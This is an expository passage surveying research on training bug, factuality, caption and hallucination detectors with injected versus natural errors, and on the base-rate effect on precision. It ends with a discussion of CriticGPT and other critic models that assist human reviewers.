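The detectors were 89 to 95 percent accurate on injected bugs. Pradel and Sen then ran them on other JavaScript files, inspected 150 of the warnings, and judged 102 to be bugs or code-quality problems. They concluded that detectors trained on injected bugs also find real ones. But inspecting warnings measures only precision, not how many bugs the detectors missed.

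*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) found a much larger gap in Python code. Its best detector gave the right location and repair for 70 percent of functions in a test set of mostly injected bugs, but for only 26 percent of the 2,374 real bugs that the researchers collected from the history of Python packages. The researchers also inspected 1,000 of the detector's warnings on popular packages and found that 19 were real bugs.

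They had collected only real bugs that their own corruption operators could have made, so the gap can't be due to kinds of error missing from the training data. The detector located 96 percent of injected wrong assignment operators, such as `=` in place of `+=`, but only 20 percent of real ones. One likely reason is that programmers notice most such bugs when they first run the code, so the ones that reach a project's history are hard to notice. A corruption operator that picks places at random also makes many obvious ones.

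### Two causes of failure

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) measured separately how much of the failure comes from the bugs and how much from the base rate. It covers three kinds of Python bug: wrong variables, wrong operators and swapped arguments. In one wrong-variable bug, a line that should have checked both `x_px` and `y_px` checked `x_px` twice.

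For each kind, they took about 150,000 functions from open-source projects and injected one random bug into a copy of each. They used these pairs to train CuBERT, a language model for code with 340 million parameters. The real bugs came from changes on GitHub that matched the same rules in reverse.

They then tested the wrong-variable detector on three sets of functions:

- The first had 336 clean functions and a copy of each with an injected bug. The detector was almost perfect.
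- The second had the same clean functions, but 336 real bugs instead of the injected ones. Precision fell by 7 percentage points and recall by 56.
- The third had the same real bugs among 61,539 clean functions. Precision fell to about 3 percent.

The second and third sets contain the same bugs, so recall stayed the same, and the lower base rate accounts for the whole drop in precision.

Precision depends on the base rate in a simple way. Suppose a share $\pi$ of $N$ functions have a bug, and the detector catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones. It then raises $\pi r N$ correct alarms and $(1-\pi) f N$ false ones. Precision is the correct alarms divided by all alarms, and $N$ cancels:

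$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

On the third set, the detector caught 119 of the 336 bugs, a recall of 35.4 percent. Its precision was 3.43 percent, so it raised about 3,470 alarms, of which about 3,350 were false. It wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of the clean functions.

With the same $r$ and $f$, precision on a balanced set would be about 87 percent. In an estimate that He and colleagues cite, correct programs outnumber buggy ones by about 2,000 to 1. At one bug in 2,000 functions, precision would be 0.3 percent, or about 300 false alarms for each bug found.

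The formula also explains the 7-point drop in precision between the first two sets. Their clean functions are identical, so the detector raised the same false alarms on both. Precision fell only because the detector raised fewer correct alarms on the second set.

Better recall alone would not have helped much. If the detector had caught all 336 bugs in the third set and raised the same false alarms, its precision would still have been only 9 percent. With its actual recall and one bug in every 2,000 functions, it could flag no more than about one in 5,600 clean functions if half its alarms were to be right.

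The detector's confidence scores are misleading for the same reason. It learned from data in which half the functions had bugs, so its scores apply only to that mix. A score of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1 that the function is flawed. If only one function in 2,000 has a bug, those odds must be divided by 1,999, which leaves a probability of about 5 percent, even if the injected bugs were perfectly realistic.

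### Training in two phases

He and colleagues addressed both causes by training the detector in two phases. The first uses the balanced set of injected bugs, which is large enough to teach the detector what to look for. The second uses 469 to 872 real bugs, depending on the kind of bug, among 73,000 to 119,000 clean functions. They put each project's real bugs and clean functions entirely in either the training set or the test set, so the detector couldn't benefit from knowing a project's code.

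With so many clean functions, a detector can get a low average loss by never raising an alarm. He and colleagues therefore used focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples. If $p$ is the probability that the detector assigns to the correct label, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^2 \log p$$

The factor $(1-p)^2$ is 0.25 when the detector gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, and 0.0001 when it gives it 0.99. Thousands of clean functions that the detector already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore add very little to the loss.

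They compared the full method with four simpler ones on real bugs at a realistic base rate. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in percent.

| Training data | Wrong variable | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3.4 / 35.4 | 9.7 / 49.1 | 1.3 / 39.8 |
| Real bugs only | 0 / 0 | 47.7 / 25.9 | 0 / 0 |
| Both, mixed in one phase | 5.7 / 24.1 | 13.0 / 41.6 | 2.0 / 32.9 |
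| Injected bugs in both phases | 35.6 / 6.3 | 26.9 / 5.9 | 44.2 / 7.7 |
| Full method | 64.8 / 13.7 | 52.3 / 44.0 | 73.7 / 5.7 |

Trained only on real bugs, two of the three detectors never reported a bug. Mixing real and injected bugs helped little, because fewer than 1 in 200 of the buggy wrong-variable examples were real. The mixture also had fewer than two bug-free functions for every buggy one, so it was far from the true base rate.

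The row with injected bugs in both phases shows the effect of the base rate without real bugs. Its second phase has the same imbalance as the full method's, and this alone raised precision on wrong variables from 3.4 to 35.6 percent but greatly reduced recall. Using real bugs in that phase instead nearly doubled that precision and more than doubled recall. For wrong operators, it raised recall from 5.9 to 44 percent.

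The full method still misses more than half of the bugs of every kind. On wrong variables, it caught 46 of the 336 bugs with 25 false alarms, while the detector trained only on injected bugs caught 119 with about 3,350. Most developers would prefer the full method, since the other detector raises about 28 false alarms for every bug it catches. But a monitor for rare and serious failures may need the other detector's higher recall more. Even the full method's precision would fall to about 14 percent if only one example in 2,000 had a bug.

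To check that two-phase training did more than trade recall for precision, He and colleagues compared average precision, which summarizes precision across all alarm thresholds. For wrong variables and wrong operators, two-phase training gave three to four times the average precision of training on injected bugs alone or on the mixture, so those detectors were better at ranking buggy code above clean code.

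The full method had no clear advantage in average precision for swapped arguments. Its precision rose from 1.3 to 73.7 percent, probably mostly because it raised fewer alarms. The 73.7 percent is a rough estimate because it is based on only 19 alarms.

The researchers then ran the detectors on the current code of other GitHub projects and inspected 100 warnings of each kind:

| Detector | Bugs | Code-quality issues | False alarms |
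|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, common style warnings removed | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Swapped arguments | 17 | 3 | 80 |

He et al. count code quality issues as correct warnings, which gives 60 percent precision for wrong-variable warnings, close to the test result. But most of the wrong-operator warnings concerned style, such as comparing a value to `None` with `==` instead of `is`. The detector had learned to flag these because some of the "real bugs" in its training data came from changes that fixed them. So a developer who collects natural errors from past corrections also has to check what those corrections were for.

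The detector did much worse on swapped arguments here than in the test. Most of the false alarms involved project-specific functions that it had not seen in training.

### Choosing harder or more realistic bugs

Some researchers have tried to improve the injected bugs themselves. BugLab, the system that Allamanis and colleagues built, trains two models together. A selector chooses which bug to put into a piece of code, and a detector tries to find and repair it. If $L$ is the detector's loss on code $c$ with bug $b$, the goal is

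$$\max_{\text{selector}} \; \min_{\text{detector}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(c, b)\big]$$

In practice, the selector and the detector train in turns. The selector proposes several bugs for each function, the detector trains on them, and the selector then learns to choose the ones on which the detector did worst.

The detector located and repaired 24.2 percent of real bugs with the learned selector, compared with 21.2 percent with random choice. On injected bugs, accuracy rose only from 69.4 to 69.6 percent, so testing on those alone would have shown almost no benefit. Adding harmless rewrites, such as renamed variables, raised the result on real bugs to 26.4 percent.

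The selector learned to make difficult bugs rather than realistic ones. Swapped arguments made up 24 percent of its choices but only 12 percent of the real bugs. Wrong comparison operators made up 7 percent of its choices and 17 percent of the real bugs.

As in Tampered ML, selecting errors that were hard to detect also let in harmless edits. For example, Python's `find` returns -1 when it finds no match and never returns anything lower, so `x.find(y) == -1` and `x.find(y) <= -1` are equivalent. Allamanis and colleagues found that their detector suggested swapping one for the other as a repair to correct code.

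He and colleagues also tried BugLab's bugs in the first phase of their own method, with a smaller type of model. For wrong operators, recall after the second phase was 32 percent, compared with 12 percent when the first phase used random bugs, and precision was higher too. For wrong variables, recall was about 1 percent with either kind of bug. Harder injected bugs can therefore be a better starting point for training, but real bugs are still needed.

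SemSeed imitates real bugs instead of looking for hard ones. *Semantic bug seeding* (2021), which introduced it, argues that fixed rules often make unrealistic bugs and usually can't insert names specific to the program. SemSeed instead reverses bug fixes. It compares the changed code before and after a fix and replaces the names and values with placeholders, as *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) explains. If a programmer fixed `i < count` by writing `i <= count`, the reversed pattern turns "A <= B" into "A < B", and SemSeed can look for other code that fits the pattern.

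The SemSeed dataset has 3,600 reversed fixes from 100 JavaScript projects. He et al. note that abstracting fixes into patterns loses information that training a detector directly on the real bugs would preserve. SemSeed's advantage is that it can produce many training examples from one fix.

Injected bugs are also less realistic if other tools would already catch them. If an operator replaces a number with a piece of text, a type checker (a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data) may find the mistake. *The Power of Types* warns that such bugs can distort test results and make a detector focus on the wrong errors during training. A developer can run the type checker first and keep only the injected bugs that it misses.

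### Detectors based on large language models

Large language models can review code without special training on injected bugs, but testing them on injected bugs still overstates their ability. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found this with code for designing computer chips. Twelve models each reviewed 42 designs in a correct version, a version with a real bug made by a language model, and a version with one injected change. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6 percent) but only 9 of 504 injected ones (1.8 percent).

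False alarms were a much bigger problem. The models rejected about 22 percent of the correct designs. On the full set of 114 correct designs, the worst model rejected 59 percent and the best, Claude Haiku 5.5, rejected 2 percent (two designs). Haiku also caught over 96 percent of the bugs, but if 1 design in 100 had a bug, only about a third of its alarms would be right.

Accuracy also depended on the order of the answer. When Mahmud had three weaker models explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, their accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. Faulty labels had distorted the first results. Six designs labeled buggy were correct and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator, yet they made up half of the bugs counted as missed until Mahmud removed them.

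Security researchers have found similar gaps between artificial and real code. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did well on a structured set of artificial vulnerabilities but struggled with real ones. Mhatre, Nader and colleagues ran a small test of three chatbots for *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (2025) and found that they did well on short textbook bugs but less well on production code. Real code is usually longer and more complex, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the bugs being artificial.

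Training on real vulnerabilities doesn't guarantee good results either. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained UniXcoder, a small language model for code, on BigVul, a popular collection of real vulnerabilities. The model was 77.6 percent accurate on held-out examples from BigVul but only 51.9 percent accurate on a separate benchmark, where guessing would score 50 percent. An earlier study had found that only a quarter of BigVul's examples were valid. When trained on a more carefully checked collection, the model was 76.7 percent accurate on the benchmark.

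Adding 2,500 vulnerabilities written by a language model raised that to 87.4 percent, but part of the benchmark came from the same generator. One of the largest gains was for passwords and keys written directly into code, where accuracy rose from 60 to 83 percent. The public collections had only 21 examples of this flaw and the benchmark needed 50, so the generator must have written more than half of them. The detector may partly have learned the generator's style. The generator also reverses the usual order by writing the flawed code first and then repairing it, so its clean examples are the edited ones.

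Results on whole projects vary widely. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran several detectors on 24 active open-source projects and estimated the share of warnings that were false:

| Detector | C and C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized tools built on language models | 81–96% | 96–100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 9% | 32% |

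Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks far better than the rest, but it raised only 22 warnings in each column. Codex also labeled the warnings, including its own, as true or false. People checked a sample of 621 labels and agreed with 94 percent of them. This makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule one out for Codex's own warnings, because there are so few.

Of 265 known vulnerabilities, Codex found 60 percent of those in C and C++ and 64 percent of those in Java. It missed many of the others because it lacked information about which of a project's own functions mattered. When the researchers listed the functions that reserve and release memory, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68 to 90 percent. A detector trained on single functions with injected bugs would not learn to look for this information elsewhere in the project.

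Limiting false alarms can still greatly reduce recall. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) summarizes a study of JavaScript in which language models missed over 75 percent of real vulnerabilities under a strict limit on false alarms.

Testing each warning before a person reads it can remove many false alarms without making the detector more cautious. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes having a model write a short program meant to trigger the reported bug, then running that program. The test may miss real bugs that are hard to trigger.

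Injected bugs can also help with writing tests. *Knowledge-Guided Synthetic Bug Feedback for LLM-Based Unit Test Generation* (2026) describes KITE, a system that injects bugs modeled on past ones and has a language model improve its tests in response. The tests caught 125 real bugs, including 19 that six other methods all missed. KITE caught 16 of those 19 only after using the injected bugs to improve its tests.

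## Detectors trained on altered text and captions

A summary of a news article can't be tested by running it, as a program can, so a detector has to compare the summary with the article and decide whether the article supports everything in the summary. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues trained a detector called FactCC to do this in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019). They cite studies from the time that found errors in up to 30 percent of machine-written summaries. In one of their examples, the summary gave a quadriplegic man his mother's name and age.

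The researchers studied such mistakes and found that most involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, so they wrote rules to produce errors of these kinds. They took single sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles, because a sentence copied from an article is certain to agree with it. A program then swapped a name or number for another from the same article, changed a pronoun, or added or removed "not". For example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". They also translated some sentences into another language and back, to get correct sentences worded differently from the article.

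This produced about a million examples, half of them flawed, for training BERT, a small language model from 2018. For the test set, the researchers labeled 503 sentences written by summarization models. FactCC's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sound and on flawed sentences, was 74 percent. Guessing scores 50 percent, and BERT scored about 52 percent when trained instead on existing datasets for two related tasks. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved summaries that defied common sense, an error that people spot easily but that is hard to express as a rule.

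Because the program recorded each edit, the researchers could also train a version that highlights the suspicious words. Crowd workers who saw these highlights took 178 seconds per sentence instead of 225. Their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25, still low on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The errors that summarizers make

Goyal and Durrett (2021) checked whether such rules produce the right errors in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They compared FactCC's rules with a second operator that uses a paraphrasing model to rewrite a correct summary. The operator keeps the model's tenth-best version, which is more likely to contain a mistake. They also classified natural errors from two kinds of summary.

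CNN and Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article, and most of their errors came from compressing or merging sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in a hospital after a trip there. Summaries in the XSum dataset condense a BBC article into one sentence and are worded much more freely. In XSum summaries by the model BART, 60 percent of the errors added something that wasn't in the article. Neither operator produced a similar mix of errors for either kind of summary.

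Goyal and Durrett then trained several detectors on each dataset. Those trained on synthetic errors scored very high on held-out synthetic examples, but their balanced accuracy on natural errors was much lower:

| Training data | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 human-labeled XSum summaries | At most 56% | 66–79% |

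Detectors trained on 2,000 natural examples did far better on XSum than detectors trained on 40,000 or more synthetic ones. This result somewhat overstates the value of the human labels, because the training and test summaries came from the same summarizers. On summaries from a different source, CNN and Daily Mail, the detectors trained on those natural examples did much worse than the ones trained on synthetic errors.

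Training the detector on where the errors were also helped. The detector that scored 79 percent had learned which words were wrong, while one that learned only whether the summary was wrong scored 66 percent.

Goyal and Durrett also noticed that a detector's score on natural errors fluctuated widely during training while its score on synthetic errors stayed constant. A developer who tests only on synthetic errors therefore can't tell when to stop training.

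### Removing the evidence instead of changing the claim

In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues (2024) got much better results from synthetic errors. They altered the document that is supposed to support the claim instead of the claim itself.

Suppose the claim is that a museum opened in 1994 and charges no admission. A language model splits this claim into two facts. For each fact, it writes two sentences that prove the fact only when combined. For the opening date, these could be "The museum opened a year after the library" and "The library opened in 1993". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all four sentences. This document and the claim form a positive example.

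For a negative example, GPT-4 writes another document that omits one sentence, such as the one about the library's opening. The claim is unchanged, but the document no longer supports it. GPT-4 also checks that the missing fact doesn't follow from the sentence that remains.

The shorter document still supports the claim that the museum charges no admission, so the researchers use that pair as another positive example. The same claim can therefore appear with both labels, and so can the same document, which means the detector has to compare the two to get the label right. In FactCC's data, by contrast, a reader who knows that Bordeaux is a city could reject "coach Bordeaux" without opening the article. Claim length remains one clue in MiniCheck's data, because a longer claim contains more facts that could lack support, but that is probably true of natural claims as well.

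A second method starts with real documents to make the training data more realistic. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, and the researchers then delete the passage's sentences one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 decides which facts in the summary the passage still supports. The researchers also pair the summary with other passages from the same document, which may support some of it in different words.

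Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples. The researchers combined these with 21,000 difficult examples from an existing dataset and trained a model with 770 million parameters. They tested it on ten human-labeled datasets, in which most of the claims came from language models and nobody had planted errors.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking the test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
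| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| AlignScore, the best earlier specialized detector | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck without the 14,000 synthetic examples | 59.9% | $0.24 |

AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples. But MiniCheck's advantage was uneven, and its accuracy ranged from 59 to 86 percent across the ten datasets. GPT-4 did no better than MiniCheck on the hardest dataset, which consists of answers to experts' questions.

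Three of the researchers relabeled 80 training examples and agreed on a final answer for each. The automatic labels matched these answers only 79 percent of the time. Many of the disputed cases were matters of judgment, such as whether a couple who lived in a village after their wedding had also married there.

Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which GPT-4 inserted errors directly into summary sentences. A detector trained on 7,000 of these examples did worse than chance on held-out examples from the museum-style method. But those test examples were also synthetic and came from the researchers' own method, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would find natural errors.

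### Captions that give themselves away

A detector trained on altered image captions may not need to compare the caption with the image. CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, often ignores word order. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tried to correct this by training CLIP on captions with swapped words, and called the result NegCLIP.

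NegCLIP did much better than CLIP on the paper's tests, which also used rearranged captions. In one test, the model had to pick the original caption from five versions with different word orders. CLIP was right 46 percent of the time and NegCLIP 86 percent, while guessing would score 20 percent. On a test that swapped the two things in a relation, accuracy rose from 63 to 81 percent.

But a model can pass such tests without looking at the image. Take a photo with the caption "The horse is eating the grass":

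1. The operator swaps the nouns, which gives "The grass is eating the horse".
2. The test presents the photo with both captions, and the model has to choose the one that fits.
3. The first caption is the obvious choice even without the photo, because grass doesn't eat.
4. Training on many such pairs favors a model that prefers plausible captions, since plausibility is easier to learn than checking who is eating what.
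5. The preference is useless for a photo of a dog chasing a cat, because "The cat is chasing the dog" is just as plausible.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SugarCrepe* with two models that read only text. One rates how plausible a sentence is, and the other rates how grammatical it is. On nine of ten existing tests, one of these "blind" models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

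They then built a test without these two shortcuts. ChatGPT wrote false captions that were fluent and plausible, such as one in which a group of people swings a tennis racket while a man watches, when the image shows the reverse. People removed any captions that still described the image, since a change such as replacing "child" with "girl" may leave a caption true.

The last step balanced the remaining differences. Let $M$ be the score from a text-only model, $T^+$ the true caption and $T^-$ the false one. The gap is

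$$g = M(T^+) - M(T^-)$$

A blind (text-only) model chooses correctly whenever $g$ is positive. Hsieh and colleagues kept equal numbers of examples with positive and negative gaps of similar size, balanced for both blind models at once, and discarded the rest. Both models then scored about 50 percent. This removes only the shortcuts that the two models measure, so others may remain.

The researchers retrained CLIP with different kinds of altered captions and tested each version on SugarCrepe and on the older style of test, which uses rule-made captions. All figures are percentages, and random guessing would score 50.

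| Altered captions in training | Old test: replaced words | Old test: swapped words | Old test: added "not" or "no" | SugarCrepe: replaced words | SugarCrepe: swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| Replaced words | 94.5 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 74.9 |
| Swapped words | 82.9 | 94.5 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| Added "not" or "no" | 77.2 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 |

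Training on swapped words added 26 points on the old test for swaps but only 5 on SugarCrepe's. Training on negated captions produced an almost perfect score on other negated captions and had almost no effect on anything else. The model could probably identify the false captions by the word "not", because ordinary captions rarely say what is missing from a picture. The smaller gains on SugarCrepe suggest that training on replaced and swapped words taught the model something about images, though much less than the old tests implied. People scored about 99 percent on both of these SugarCrepe tests.

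### What minimal edits leave out

Editing in both directions is one way to keep a model from using signs of editing. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit about 2,400 film reviews, turning positive reviews negative and negative ones positive with as few changes as possible. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

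A classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the original reviews, was 80 percent accurate on other originals but only 51 percent on edited ones. It had learned, for example, that "horror" suggests a bad review and "romantic" a good one. The workers had no reason to change these words, so each word appeared about equally often with both labels in the combined data. Training on both sets raised accuracy to 84 percent on originals and 87 percent on edited reviews.

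Training on the combined set also helped with reviews that nobody had edited. BERT was 85 percent accurate on Amazon product reviews after this training, compared with 80 percent after training on the same number of original film reviews.

The edits left traces that let BERT tell edited reviews from originals 77 percent of the time. These traces were fairly harmless because the edited reviews included both positive and negative ones. In a dataset where every edited item is flawed, the same traces would reveal the label.

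Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit pairs of sentences labeled by whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. On the standard dataset, a model given only the second sentence was right 69 percent of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. In the edited data, the same second sentence appears with different first sentences and different labels, so it no longer predicts the label by itself. A model trained on only the second sentences of that data did no better than guessing. MiniCheck's repeated claims work in much the same way.

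Joshi and He argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that training on minimal edits can also make a model rely too narrowly on the features that were edited. In their example, the first sentence describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the second describes the two children as eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. A simple model trained on this pair would rely only on the verb, so it would miss the contradiction if someone changed "two children" to "three children" instead.

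To test this, Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained a language model on 700 pairs of one type at a time. When trained on inserted words, the model was 79 percent accurate on new insertions but only 68 percent on replaced words and 55 percent on negations. When trained on the same number of ordinary examples, it was 75, 75 and 69 percent accurate, respectively. On a question-answering dataset, however, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit they tested.

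Varying the types of edit helped more than adding examples. With the total held at 1,400 examples, adding more types raised accuracy on a separate dataset. But when the number of edited sentence pairs grew without control over the types, the edited data lost its advantage over ordinary data at around 2,000 examples. The edits also strengthened an old shortcut, treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, because workers often used the word to create one. On examples where "not" didn't signal a contradiction, accuracy was 50 percent after training on edited data and 58 percent after training on ordinary data.

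In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman likewise found no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data. Larger edits may work better. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model rewrote reviews more freely, and classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on the crowd workers' minimal edits in most tests on text from other sources.

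### Synthetic and natural hallucinations

Researchers now usually call a language model's unsupported statements hallucinations, and they still create them deliberately to get labeled examples. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label, and that they vary between models. For *HAD* (2025), GPT-4o inserted errors of specified types into correct answers. GPT-4o then checked the results, and about 82 percent passed, leaving 90,088 flawed examples.

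Doubts about realism have persisted. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination datasets, warns that good results on synthetic errors don't necessarily transfer to natural ones. It describes a middle option, in which a model makes its own errors under conditions chosen to provoke them, but this overrepresents the kinds of errors those conditions provoke. In machine translation, *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites Guerreiro and colleagues' criticism that planted errors differ fundamentally from natural ones, which include endless repetition and sentences unrelated to the source text.

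A developer can also have a strong model label natural errors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) has Claude label such errors in text from Llama models. The paper uses planted errors only to check the labels, and acknowledges that natural errors are often subtler.

In one test, a detector trained only on synthetic errors still worked on real ones, but less well. *HalluGen* (2025) studies software that restores damaged or incomplete images and sometimes invents details. Its detector was scored on how often it ranked a random flawed image as more suspicious than a random sound one, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.91 on synthetic details that contradicted the original measurement, 0.77 on synthetic details consistent with it, and 0.73 on the output of real restoration software. The score on real output may be lower simply because the real errors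 were more like the consistent kind, which is harder to detect.

*HalluPeer* (2026) applies the method to false statements in reviews of scientific papers. Two experts read 1,161 real reviews alongside the papers and found 20 such errors, or one in about 58 reviews. The researchers used these reviews to test detectors trained only on synthetic errors. The test is demanding because natural errors are so rare. A detector that caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 10 percent of the sound reviews would raise about 114 false alarms, and only about 15 percent of its alarms would be right. Twenty natural errors would also be far too few to train a detector for comparison.

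## Critics trained on inserted bugs

OpenAI's first critics learned from natural mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on critiques that people had written of model-written summaries. Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries than reviewers who worked alone. Planted flaws appeared only in the test, where some labelers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and recorded what it was. Other labelers found that flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's help and 27 percent without it. The recorded flaws helped check that reviewers were finding real problems, because people who see many critiques may start to accept false ones. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the reviewers'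 critiques valid when reviewers had help and 73 percent when they didn't.

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, on data that included deliberately inserted bugs. CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model from 2024 that reviews code written by ChatGPT, mostly in Python. The study is still the main experiment on injected errors in AI oversight.

### How contractors made the training data

Most of the training data came from the following procedure:

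1. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written, inserting a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
3. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code three times, to confirm that it missed the bug at least once.
4. The contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug.
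5. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
6. They used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The check in step 3 is lenient. A bug that the critic catches 80 percent of the time still passes the check about half the time ($1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$), and the researchers didn't strictly enforce it. Even so, the check made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the critics and the researchers. The researchers twice replaced the critic used in the check, so contractors wrote much of the data against an early version of CriticGPT.

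McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs because they expected several problems with ranking critiques of unaltered code. Many answers have no serious bug, so critiques of them teach a critic little. When an answer does have one, the contractor may not notice that every critique missed it, or may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is true, and may then rank the critiques by style. A contractor who has just inserted a bug knows at least one problem that a good critique must mention. Contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of an inserted bug. Because the contractors edited code written by ChatGPT, the examples were also closer to what the critic would later review than an existing collection of bugs would have been.

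DeepBugs and FactCC learned directly from the label "flawed", whereas CriticGPT learned from people's rankings of critiques. Knowing about the inserted bug helped people rank the critiques more reliably.

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. To control this trade-off, the researchers added a search when the critic is in use. It repeatedly forces the critic to quote another passage of the code and comment on it, which produces 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

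$$\text{reward} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favors longer critiques. The researchers usually chose a setting that gave about four comments per critique.

### Results on inserted and natural bugs

The researchers tested CriticGPT on two sets of bugs. The first contained inserted bugs held back from training. The second contained natural bugs from ChatGPT's answers, where a rater had given the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find.

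On the inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more than contractors who reviewed the same code, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. On the natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 percent of the time. Its lead could be smaller there even if its critiques were no worse, because people also write better critiques of bugs that are easier to find.

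A comparison with another model is better evidence that CriticGPT's training carried over to natural bugs. The researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on ordinary ChatGPT data, with a setup and training time similar to CriticGPT's. On the natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search had higher precision and recall than this model.

The researchers also trained critics only on rankings of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both sets of bugs. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed too often when the code had no known bug, which led to a worse reward model. If so, inserted bugs helped mainly by making the rankings consistent, and less by showing the critic what bugs look like. But GPT-4, not people, scored this comparison, and the result applies only to the amount of computing power the researchers used.

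The natural set has a limitation that affects all these results. It contains only errors that a person had already caught. Suppose raters notice 60 of every 100 natural bugs, and a critic catches 90 percent of those but only 30 percent of the rest. Its recall on this test set would be 90 percent, while its recall on all natural bugs would be

$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 66\%$$

The bugs that people miss are the ones for which they most need a critic.

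One experiment looked for errors that people had missed. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor found that the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings in only 6 percent of cases.

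The difference is large, but the two figures aren't fully comparable. The 24 percent covers only the answers the critic had selected as more suspicious by reporting a problem in them. That selection is itself useful for deciding which answers to recheck. A convincing but false critique could also have lowered some ratings, and this experiment, unlike that of Saunders and colleagues, had no recorded flaws to check the critiques against.

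### Missed errors and invented bugs

Relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The rankings probably encouraged this. A comment about a type of error that contractors seldom insert will seldom match the known bug, so leaving it out shortens the critique and rarely means missing that bug.

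On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search was sometimes less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, perhaps partly because ChatGPT had more training. The search compensated by forcing longer critiques, but these also contained more false claims.

CriticGPT still often reported bugs that did not exist. It reported fewer invented or trivial problems than ChatGPT, but many more than people did. One critique shows both the value of the method and this weakness. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only in the directory `/safedir`, and that checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT correctly reported that files in a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass the check, which is a security hole. It also listed as a problem that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

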